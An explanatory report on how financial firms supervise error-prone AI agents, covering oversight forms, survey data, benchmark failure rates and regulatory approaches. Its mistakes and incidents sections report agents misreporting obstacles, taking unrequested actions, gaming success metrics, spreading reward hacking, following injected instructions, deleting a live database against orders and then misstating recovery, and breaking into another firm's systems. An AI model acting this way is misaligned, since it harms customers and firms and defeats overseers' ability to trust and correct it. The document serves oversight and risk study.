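# Supervising imperfect AI agents in limited roles, with regulated finance as the main case

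## What is an AI agent with a limited job, and what does supervising it involve?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out with software tools, without a person directing each step. Banks, insurers and brokers use agents to answer customers, write software and check fraud alerts, and a few let them move money or place trades. The firms know that their agents make mistakes. Supervising an agent means limiting its job, deciding which of its actions need a person's approval, watching the rest, and being able to stop it and fix what goes wrong. Finance is a useful case to study because its regulators have overseen automated trading for years and have written a good deal about agents.

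Definitions of an AI agent differ slightly. Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, describes agents in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* as systems that plan, decide and act towards goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, similarly describes them in its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as autonomous systems that plan, reason and carry out complex goals. Neither definition specifies how much independence a program needs to count as an agent, which makes surveys of adoption less reliable.

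### How an agent works

One hypothetical example is a bank's refund agent, which settles disputed card payments. A customer claims that a payment was fraudulent or that the goods never arrived, and the bank must either return the money or refuse.

Suppose the claim is about a £60 pair of shoes that never arrived. The agent's goal is to settle the dispute under the bank's refund rules. It reads the payment record and checks the courier's tracking data. The tracking number belongs to a different parcel, so the agent changes its plan and writes to the shop for proof of delivery. The shop sends none before the deadline, so the agent posts a £60 credit to the customer's account, reads the account to confirm that the credit went through, and closes the case. Throughout, the agent reads the information it has, chooses a tool, acts and checks the result, and it repeats these steps until it reaches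 the goal.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, names four abilities that separate an AI agent from a plain language model, which only produces text in reply to a prompt. An agent breaks a goal into tasks, calls outside tools and data, tracks its progress from step to step, and revises its plan.

The bank's ledger is a live system (engineers say "production system"), where an action changes real records, money or services. If the refund agent misapplies the refund rules, the ledger is immediately wrong. Someone has to find the entry and reverse it, and by then the customer may have spent the money. A chatbot that misstates the rules, by contrast, gives the customer a wrong answer, and somebody may still notice the error before acting on it.

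Mistakes also carry over into later steps, so if an agent misreads a tracking number at the second step, it uses the wrong number at the fifth. Many financial systems chain several agents together, so that one fetches a loan applicant's file, another prices the risk and a third issues the terms. Han calls it a handoff when one agent passes its output to the next, and points out that rearranging the agents can change what the system does even when the underlying model stays the same.

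A bank could settle disputes with an ordinary program that refunds any first claim under £20 and sends everything else to staff. An engineer can read those rules, list every path through them and test each one. The refund agent, by contrast, can contact the shop when a tracking number belongs to someone else's parcel, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. This flexibility lets the agent handle untidy cases that fixed rules don't anticipate, but it also means that no test can cover every route the agent might take.

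An agent may also change from month to month, because an outside supplier often controls the model and updates it on its own schedule. In one of Han's credit experiments, a routine model update changed an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to move it across the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not have reproduced the original refusal.

### Capability, scope and autonomy

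An agent's abilities, scope and autonomy are separate, though people often confuse them. Its abilities depend on the model, the tools and the logins the firm has given it. If the refund agent's login to the payment system also permits closing accounts, the agent can close accounts, regardless of its instructions. Its scope is the set of actions the firm has authorised it to take. Its autonomy is how much it may do before a person must decide something.

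An agent's scope and autonomy can vary independently. A bank might authorise its agent to refund any card payment but require a clerk to approve each refund, which gives the agent wide scope but little autonomy. An agent that only sends balance statements, with nobody checking them, has narrow scope and a great deal of autonomy.

Han sorts delegated authority into four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. In lending, an agent at the first level retrieves credit data, at the second it recommends terms, at the third it issues terms that a person has approved, and at the fourth it approves, denies or prices the loan by itself. The same model could do all four jobs, but how much the lender must be able to explain afterwards depends on the level. A firm that describes its agent only by its model therefore leaves out most of what a supervisor needs to know. The UK's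 Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

Much of the trouble starts when an agent is able to do more than it is authorised to do. Ruppert lists the risk that an agent may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. The Alliance is a non-profit security body, but the April 2026 study was commissioned by Zenity, which sells security software for agents and so benefits from a high number. Still, an agent can only exceed its permissions in this way if the firm gave it more access than the job required.

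An agent works in a constrained domain when the firm has fixed its tasks, data, tools and counterparties in advance and it should not act outside them. The refund agent handles only disputed card payments. It reads dispute files, payment records and delivery data, it can post a credit or send a refusal, and it deals only with the bank's cardholders and the shops they paid. These limits don't make the model more accurate, but they let a supervisor list nearly everything that can go wrong (a refund to the wrong person, a wrong refusal, a wrong amount, a double payment) and count how often each error happens. The limits may exist only in the agent's instructions or also in the software around it.

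### Forms of human oversight

Handing work to someone who may make mistakes or want something different is an old problem. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made this point about AI agents in a November 2026 speech, which Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises. Forms of human oversight of agents differ mainly in when the person gets involved.

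The strictest form of supervision is human-in-the-loop, in which a person approves each action before it takes effect. The figures in this example are all assumptions. The refund agent settles 10,000 disputes a month and gets 1% wrong (its error rate), which produces 100 wrong outcomes. A human review costs £4 and catches 70% of errors (the catch rate). If staff review every case, the bank pays £40,000 a month, catches 70 errors and misses 30. Each error caught costs about £571.

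A bank that does not want to spend that much on small, routine refunds can use approval triggers. These are conditions, such as a large amount or an unfamiliar payee, that make the agent stop and ask a person for approval. The agent issues all other refunds without a prior check.

Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the agent acts alone while a person watches and steps in when needed. This costs less per case but depends on the person noticing problems in time. The refund agent can post a credit in a moment, so the person watching will usually see refunds only after they have gone out. According to TechCentral (2026), the Financial Stability Board warns in its draft that agents could stray from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene.

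Managers can also supervise without reviewing individual cases, by deciding what the agent is for, which sums it may handle, what error rate the bank will tolerate and when to revisit those choices. Some faults can be seen only at this level. If the bank's refund rules are unfair, for example, a clerk who checks each refund against those rules won't catch the unfairness.

Supervision also involves being able to stop the agent. A kill switch halts it or withdraws its power to act, for example by cancelling its login to the payment system, but does not undo actions already taken. At 10,000 disputes a month, the refund agent closes roughly 330 a day. If the bank discovers a fault a day late, staff will have about 330 settled cases to recheck, even if the bank uses the switch immediately.

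Appeal by the person affected comes last and, unlike the rest, relies on someone outside the firm. Appeals expose mistaken refusals much better than mistaken payments, because a customer who wrongly receives £60 has no reason to complain. Even mistaken refusals come to light this way only where customers know they can object and a person with authority to change the outcome reads the objection.

Official texts cover appeal less than approval and monitoring. The closest UK statement came in October 2026 from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators that includes the FCA. Legal 500 reports that the regulators asked businesses to consider who is accountable and how users obtain redress. The statement was about personal agents, which act for a consumer, whereas the refund agent acts for the bank. But the regulators' general position, that an agent's autonomy does not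 reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, applies to both.

An appeal is of little use if nobody can establish what happened. The bank therefore needs an audit trail, a protected record from which others can reconstruct what the agent did, with what data and under whose authority.

### What financial firms use agents for

FINRA's staff asked member firms about their agents, and Ruppert sorts what they heard into six types:

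- Conversational agents take a request in speech or writing and carry it out across several systems.
- Software development agents write, test and debug code and manage the infrastructure it runs on.
- Fraud detection and prevention agents run routine fraud checks and escalate suspicious cases.
- Trade and anti-money-laundering surveillance agents monitor alerts and trading for manipulation, insider dealing and other prohibited practices.
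- Process automation and optimisation agents run business workflows and make decisions within defined parameters.
- Trade execution agents analyse markets, devise strategies and carry out transactions.

The refund agent would belong to the process automation group. Ruppert presents the list as observations of what firms are beginning to explore, and it creates no new legal requirements.

It is harder to establish how many firms use agents. The newest figures are in the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Other sources are an academic survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), and a survey of security staff, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026). Two companies with a commercial interest also ran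 surveys. The consultancy KPMG's result appears in PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), and the chipmaker Nvidia's in IT-Online's *Financial services leans into AI* (2026).

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | July 2026 | 105 UK firms answering in full, out of 196 | The two regulators | 80% have deployed agents |
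| Cloud Security Alliance | January to March 2026 | 340 IT and security professionals worldwide | Anjuna, a security vendor | 62% use agents |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | 203 fintechs and 149 traditional firms | The Centre, with UK Foreign Office support | 52% are adopting agents, 29% only as pilots |
| KPMG, in PYMNTS | June 2026 | Banks, number not given | KPMG | 51% are piloting agents |
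| Nvidia, in IT-Online | Published January 2026 | More than 800 industry professionals | Nvidia | 21% have deployed agents |

The figures differ partly because the UK regulators ran their survey months after Cambridge and Nvidia ran theirs. Much of the difference comes from what each survey counted. The Alliance used a definition broad enough to include simple task bots, and KPMG's figure covers pilots, which may never connect to a live system. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the UK survey was voluntary. Firms that are keen on AI may have been more likely to answer, so the survey's 80% would be a poor estimate for the whole sector.

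The UK survey gives more detail about what firms let their agents do. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks down the results, with some firms counted in more than one category. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of firms and carried out actions within predefined rules at 46%. At 22%, they needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% of firms, about two of the 105, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. Most agents recommend while people decide and execute, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

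The Alliance's results are similar. Among organisations with agents, 7% gave them no autonomy, 55% kept active human oversight, 33% let them act alone in low-risk situations and 5% (about 3% of everyone surveyed) let them act alone on critical matters. However, the two surveys define "conditional autonomy" differently. In the UK survey it means that some actions need approval, while the Alliance uses it for agents that act alone when the risk is low. The Alliance also applies "human in the loop" to any arrangement with active oversight, which could include a person who only watches.

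The Alliance found that customer service was the most common use among organisations with agents, at 63%, followed by cybersecurity and IT operations at 47%. Trading and investment was at 20%, which includes conventional algorithmic trading. Use was lower among the UK firms. DIGIT reports that 16% used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. The share using agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes was at most 9% for each task, even including plans for the coming year. A refund agent that decides a customer's claim and then pays it would be doing the last two.

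## How often do AI agents get financial work wrong, and in what ways?

The public test closest to the refund agent's job is τ-Banking, in which an agent handles customers' requests, including disputes over transactions, at a simulated bank. On 1 December 2026 the best model scored 51.3%, according to *τ³-Banking Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The top scores for bookkeeping and financial research are nearer 70%, but those tests give credit for partly correct answers.

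A bank should not expect its own agent to fail this often, because it can give the agent easier tasks. Test designers pick hard tasks because they cannot rank models with a test that every model passes. The tests are more useful for showing which kinds of work agents get wrong, and how.

### Customer service at a simulated bank

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 tasks for τ-Banking, such as replacing a lost card, closing an account or disputing a transaction. A language model plays the customer and follows a script at key points. For example, it may say halfway through that the missing card has turned up in a jacket pocket. The bank's products and internal rules fill 698 short documents. An average task requires information from about 19 of them and between nine and ten uses of a software tool. The agent has to find some of the tools in the documents before it can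 use them.

The agent passes if the accounts, cards and transactions in the bank's database match the correct result at the end of the conversation. Otherwise it fails, even if it sounded helpful. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the agent fails if it does so, because the bank's rules and the card's history require it to cancel the card.

When Shi and colleagues published the test in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. When they gave agents the relevant documents, the best score was only 39.7%. Finding the rules was therefore only part of the difficulty, and agents often misapplied rules they already had.

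The best score has since doubled. Sierra, the customer-service software company that developed the test, reported a score of 37.4% for GPT-5.5 in *τ-knowledge*. In Artificial Analysis's December ranking, three models scored above 50%: Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The testers did not all use the same search tools, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

Agents do much better when the rulebook is short. Sierra notes that leading models routinely pass 80% of tasks in its older tests of airline, retail and telecoms customer service, which give the agent most of the procedures at the start. The work of a refund agent that handles one kind of request under a few pages of rules is probably closer to those tests than to τ-Banking.

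### Bookkeeping and financial research

Agents' scores on accounting tests vary widely depending on whether partly correct answers count. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on month-end bookkeeping for ten invented companies. Mercor, which sells training data for AI models, built the test with Ramp, a finance software company. Each company has accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs that contain deliberate contradictions. The agent gets a short request that doesn't specify a method and usually doesn't name the files. In one sample task, the agent must compare a law firm's record of costs advanced for clients with its general ledger and find any costs in the wrong category.

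Accountants wrote 160 such tasks, with an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria each. A language model marks the answers, and it agreed with human experts on 97% of criteria. In July 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. However, a set of accounts that meets only half the criteria is still wrong. Benchek and colleagues also counted the tasks on which a model met every criterion at least once in eight attempts, and no model did so on more than 21.5% of the tasks.

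By late November the top score had risen to 71.5% of criteria, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Mercor had cut the set to 100 tasks by then, which may explain some of the rise. Mercor still finds that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

*FinBalance* (2026) tests a narrower job, in which a model reads a company's source documents, writes the journal entries and produces a balance sheet. The best of six models got 46% of balance sheets exactly right. The researchers also ran the models' journal entries through an ordinary ledger program, and the resulting balance sheets did not always match the ones the models had produced. A firm can avoid that particular mistake by having the ledger program calculate the balance sheet.

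AI agents do better at simple, repetitive bookkeeping. In a software vendor's April 2026 test, reported by ERP News, models were more than 90% accurate at classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but much weaker at the month-end close. Even so, if the refund agent handled its 10,000 monthly disputes with 90% accuracy, it would make 1,000 errors a month, ten times the number assumed earlier.

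In financial research, the agent only reads and writes, and a person can check its answer before anyone acts on it. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranks models on the tasks of a junior financial analyst, mostly questions about listed companies' published filings. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 60.8%.

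That ranking uses version 2.1 of the test. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* describes the previous version, which graded each answer against a list of weighted checks. Some checks were "dealbreakers", facts or figures that a satisfactory answer must contain. An answer that missed a dealbreaker scored zero, and any other answer earned credit for the checks it passed. The best model scored 65.4%. When Vals AI required every check to pass, the best score fell to 50.9% or 55.8% (it gives both figures), so even the leading model got about half its answers entirely right.

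The best scores also varied by type of question, from 84.8% for analysing company earnings to 34.5% for building financial models. Scores from the old and new versions of the test can't be compared to measure progress, because the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.6% on the old version and 67.9% on the new one.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (December 2025) placed an agent in a simulated wealth manager's office. The study attributes the agent's failures less to weak mathematics than to trouble logging in, finding the right files, following naming rules and delivering the result. Step-by-step instructions generally improved accuracy. This is some evidence for limiting agents to constrained domains, although the study covers only one simulated office and predates the current models.

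### Why an average score overstates dependability

A bank needs its agent to get the same kind of case right every time, and an average score does not show whether it does. Researchers therefore also report pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of each other, then

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will succeed eight times in a row with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%.

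A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Under the same assumption it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so it rises with each attempt, while pass^k falls. Pass@k is a fair measure for work like programming, where an engineer can run several versions and keep one that passes the tests, but it is a poor guide to payments, because every attempt moves money.

The same multiplication applies to the steps within a task. If an agent must get 50 steps right and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole task correctly about 61% of the time.

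| Success rate of each attempt or step | 8 in a row | 50 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 66% | 8% |
| 99% | 92% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

To finish 99% of its 50-step tasks correctly, an agent could afford only about one wrong step in 5,000.

These figures assume that failures are independent, but real failures usually aren't. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of τ-Banking tasks on a single attempt. If its failures were independent, it would complete only about 2% of tasks four times in a row, but Sierra measured 20.6%. The model gets some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time.

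It matters to a supervisor whether an agent fails at random or always on the same kind of case. Suppose two refund agents each settle 95% of disputes correctly. Agent A has a 5% chance of failing each time it handles a dispute. Agent B always fails on partial refunds, which make up 5% of disputes, and settles the rest correctly every time. If the bank tested the agents by running each dispute eight times, Agent A would get all eight right on 66% of disputes and Agent B on 95%.

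Agents A and B both score 95% on average, but the bank would need different checks for each. It could fix most of Agent B's errors by sending partial refunds to a clerk. Running Agent B twice and comparing the answers would not help, because the agent would make the same mistake both times. Comparing two runs would catch most of Agent A's errors, but sending certain types of dispute to a clerk would not help.

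Accounting agents show much of the same inconsistency as Agent A. Benchek and colleagues found that no model completed more than 2.6% of tasks in all eight attempts, although one model completed 21.5% at least once. Customer service agents seem more consistent. Princeton HAL, a project that evaluates agents, scores consistency separately from accuracy. On its test of airline customer service, GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% for accuracy and 0.84 out of 1 for consistency.

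Steps within a task are not independent either. An agent that checks its own work can correct a mistake, as the refund agent does when it reads the account after posting a credit. Success is then more likely than multiplying the steps' success rates suggests. But an uncorrected error can affect everything that depends on it. AccountingBench, a test by the start-up Penrose Labs, had models keep a real software company's books for a year. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* quotes the researchers' finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but the models did worse as the year went on. Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so a mistake stays in the books until somebody corrects it.

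A single cause can also produce errors for many customers at once. If a supplier's update changes how the model reads courier records, the refund agent may mishandle 90 of one day's 330 or so disputes after weeks with almost no errors. Its error rate for the month could still be 1%.

### Why a long time horizon does not mean a low error rate

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR. It is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A ten-hour horizon refers to ten hours of human work, which the agent may finish much faster.

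METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it now doubles every 3.6 months. This progress makes many financial tasks possible that agents could not attempt two years ago.

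A 50% success rate is convenient for comparing models, but no bank could operate at it. A refund agent handling 10,000 disputes a month would get 5,000 wrong at that rate, and 2,000 wrong even at 80%. Requiring a higher success rate also shortens the horizon sharply. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

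Extending the same curve to 99% success would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, but that number is unreliable because it lies far beyond the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes no 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, as the 50% and 80% horizons have.

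Even the 50% figure can be very uncertain. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The range was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee adds that the tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, while office work depends on other people and changing goals. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests.

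OpenAI's internal data also suggest slower progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by Naam, compares METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete with OpenAI's figures for tasks its own staff gave to AI. The length of the staff tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. The comparison covers research work at one company over a few months, so it is weak evidence about banks, but it does suggest that a firm should measure its agent on its own cases before relying on a published horizon.

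### What kinds of mistake do agents make?

An overall error rate is of limited use in designing safeguards, because a wrong figure, a gap the agent didn't mention and an unauthorised payment need different ones. Agents' mistakes fall roughly into five kinds, and one case may involve several.

The most familiar kind of error is a wrong fact, calculation or inference. Benchek and colleagues examined poor answers from the three best models in their July test and classed 59% to 79% of the failures as faulty reasoning. Failures to gather information or follow instructions made up only about a quarter. They also tried a more elaborate version of the software that runs the agent, with checks on its tool calls and helper agents for smaller jobs, but it raised scores by an average of just 1.2 percentage points. So for hard accounting work, better software around the model does not make up for the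 model's own mistakes.

Omissions are harder to spot because the finished work can look complete. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a model that finds a discrepancy early in a task and then omits it from the final journal entry, or contradicts it. An agent may also fail to mention that something kept it from doing the work properly. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions.

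If the refund agent cannot open the courier's records, it might decide the dispute without them and write a summary that looks complete. A clerk who reads only the summary would have no reason to doubt it. The bank could guard against this by having the payment software check that the agent opened the records.

Agents also do things nobody asked for. Sierra found that many models carry out the right actions in τ-Banking and then add others that seem helpful, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a replacement card. The extra action changes the bank's records, so the agent fails the task. A test that marks only the final written answer would miss this, as in APEX-Accounting, where the marker does not see what the agent did along the way. A firm that relies on such a test may discover the behaviour only once its agent is in use.

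A fourth weakness is that an agent may follow instructions hidden in the material it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and documents as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the parts that have authority from those that don't. A dishonest shop could send the refund agent a proof of delivery with an instruction to refuse all claims against that shop.

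*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) tested whether attackers can hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the material the agents read. Its tests include a simulated bank account. In one type of case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains planted instructions to send money to the attacker. Across 629 test cases in several settings, the attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents less than 25% of the time. That figure is out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested. But an attacker can try repeatedly with little effort, and even a low success rate matters when the agent can make payments.

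Finally, an agent may find a way to score well on the measure of its success without doing the work. If the bank judges its refund agent by how many disputes it closes, the agent could close difficult ones without investigating them. The security start-up Gray Swan tests for cheating in 25 scenarios and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

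Gray Swan's scenarios give models an opportunity to cheat, so these rates would not carry over to routine refunds. Still, the rates differ widely between models, and they do not follow the accuracy rankings. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.8% on Vals AI's finance test, five points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, but it cheated in most of Gray Swan's runs, while Astra almost never did. A bank that chose its model on accuracy alone could end up with one of the models that cheat most often.

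Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

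These were experiments, and a bank's agents may have fewer chances to cheat or to see each other cheat. But the result means that a firm that passes work along a chain of agents cannot assume the chain will behave as each agent did when tested alone. Blocking one bad output may also not be enough if other agents have already seen it.

### Incidents on live systems

The best-known accident with a language-model agent happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an American software company. Lemkin, who described the events publicly as they unfolded, had told the agent to change nothing more without permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored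 it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. The agent had exceeded its scope and then given Lemkin wrong information, which could have made the damage permanent if he had believed it. Lemkin's instruction was clear, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

Another case involved small but real payments. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also sold goods for less than they cost and let staff talk it into discounts. The shop lost money, but far less than Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in 2012 because of a faulty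 trading program that had no language model in it.

The most serious case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

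## Should agents be supervised like employees, statistical models or trading algorithms?

Financial firms already supervise three kinds of decision-maker that they expect to make mistakes: employees, statistical models and trading algorithms. A bank that uses an AI agent can start by adapting the rules and habits it has for any of the three, but no one set fits an agent well by itself. The rules for trading algorithms are the best guide to limiting damage, but they apply mainly to quantities, and much of an agent's work isn't quantitative.

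### Employees

If the bank hired a clerk to do the refund agent's job, it would let the clerk approve refunds up to, say, £100 and require the clerk to send larger claims to a manager. The manager would answer for the clerk's work, take over the difficult cases and review a sample of closed files each month. When the clerk left, the bank would cancel the clerk's login.

A manager can supervise a clerk without knowing how the clerk's mind works, which makes it attractive to treat an agent the same way. The arrangement can handle cases that no rulebook covers, and a person always answers for the result. Banks also already have the systems and procedures this requires. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026), two trade bodies, report that some institutions give each agent its own identity and manage it like a human system user, with access based on its role.

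The Financial Stability Board went further in its June 2026 draft. The last item on its long list of steps that firms take to oversee agents was adapting human resources controls and processes to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The document is non-binding, and the Board did not explain which processes it meant.

The final text, published on 15 October 2026, drops the phrase "synthetic employees". According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, firms should instead recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The Board attributed its changes on agents as a whole to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls involved. The replacement sentence comes closest to giving a specific reason for dropping the phrase.

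Some of the feedback had opposed the phrase. The Global Financial Markets Association's *GFMA Comment on the Financial Stability Board's Consultation Report* (2026) accepted that some controls on agents may resemble controls on employees, but the trade body wanted firms to focus on accountability, traceability and risk-based oversight rather than on the label. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* makes the same objection in almost the same words, and the bank adds that it supports many of the trade associations' comments, so the two probably count as one opinion. The Financial Stability Board lists more than 100 respondents, and these two responses don't show what the others thought.

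Neither objected to the controls themselves. JPMorgan Chase wants every agent to have an identifiable human owner and no more access than its purpose requires. It also wants records that distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software.

The label still matters, because supervising employees depends partly on things that an agent doesn't have. Ruppert notes that agents lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without writing it down. They may also lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A clerk who receives forty claims against the same shop in one morning will probably mention it, even if the refund rules don't cover it. An agent with more general knowledge of payments than the clerk may still settle the claims one by one, because nobody told it that such a pattern matters at this bank. The bank therefore has to write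 down more for an agent than for a person, and it may discover what it left out only when something goes wrong.

A clerk also has a job and a reputation to lose, which discourages carelessness and theft when the manager isn't looking. A bank can stop an agent by cancelling its login, but it has no good reason to expect the threat of cancellation to make the agent more careful.

Sampling is also less reassuring for an agent than for a clerk. The chance that a random sample of files contains at least one error follows the same formula as pass@k, with the error rate in place of the success rate. If 1% of files contain an error, a manager who reads 50 has about a 40% chance of finding one. A 95% chance requires reading about 300. The arithmetic is the same for a clerk, but a missed fault usually does less harm because one clerk handles only part of the work.

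Say ten clerks share the bank's 10,000 monthly disputes, and one of them misunderstands the rule on partial refunds, which make up 5% of cases. About 50 customers get the wrong result. The other clerks decide similar cases differently, so there is a fair chance that someone notices. If one agent handles all the disputes and makes the same mistake, it gets all 500 partial refunds wrong, and there are no conflicting decisions to reveal the error.

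Finally, a clerk who did well last year is probably still a good clerk, but an agent's year of good work under one prompt is weaker evidence of how it will perform under a new one. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a line from the final text about agents' actions and capabilities changing over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

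### Statistical models

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and everyone involved knows that some estimates will be wrong. The models are manageable because a bank can measure their errors, both before and after putting them into use, and can have someone other than the builders do the measuring. This approach seems to suit AI agents, whose mistakes are hard to predict by intuition but fairly easy to count when the right answer is known.

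For fifteen years the main American guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The regulators identified two sources of risk, errors in the model and the use of a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit.

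Their remedy was validation, which had three parts:

- Validators examined whether the model's design and assumptions made sense, and what evidence supported them.
- After the model went into use, the bank monitored whether it still worked as intended and compared it with alternatives.
- The bank compared the model's estimates with what actually happened. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 6% did, something was wrong.

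SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understood the model, had no stake in its approval and had enough influence to get it changed. In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI.

Validation can lead a bank to hold back a system. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to outperform the bank's existing model, which didn't use AI. It didn't do so consistently in tests, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept using the existing one.

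To validate the refund agent, a team that didn't build it would first run it on past disputes for which the bank already knows the right outcome. The team would count the errors and look for the kinds of dispute where they are most common. Once the agent was in use, the team would keep comparing its decisions with the results of appeals and rechecks.

#### How free choice of steps strains validation

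A credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number, whereas an agent chooses its own steps. An agent that picks one of six tools at each of ten steps could follow 6^10, or about 60 million, different sequences, not counting differences in the messages it might write.

However many routes the agent can take, validators can estimate its error rate from a random sample of disputes, much as pollsters can estimate an election result without questioning every voter. If the agent gets 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen disputes wrong, its true error rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%. This assumes that future disputes resemble the sample and that nobody changes the agent.

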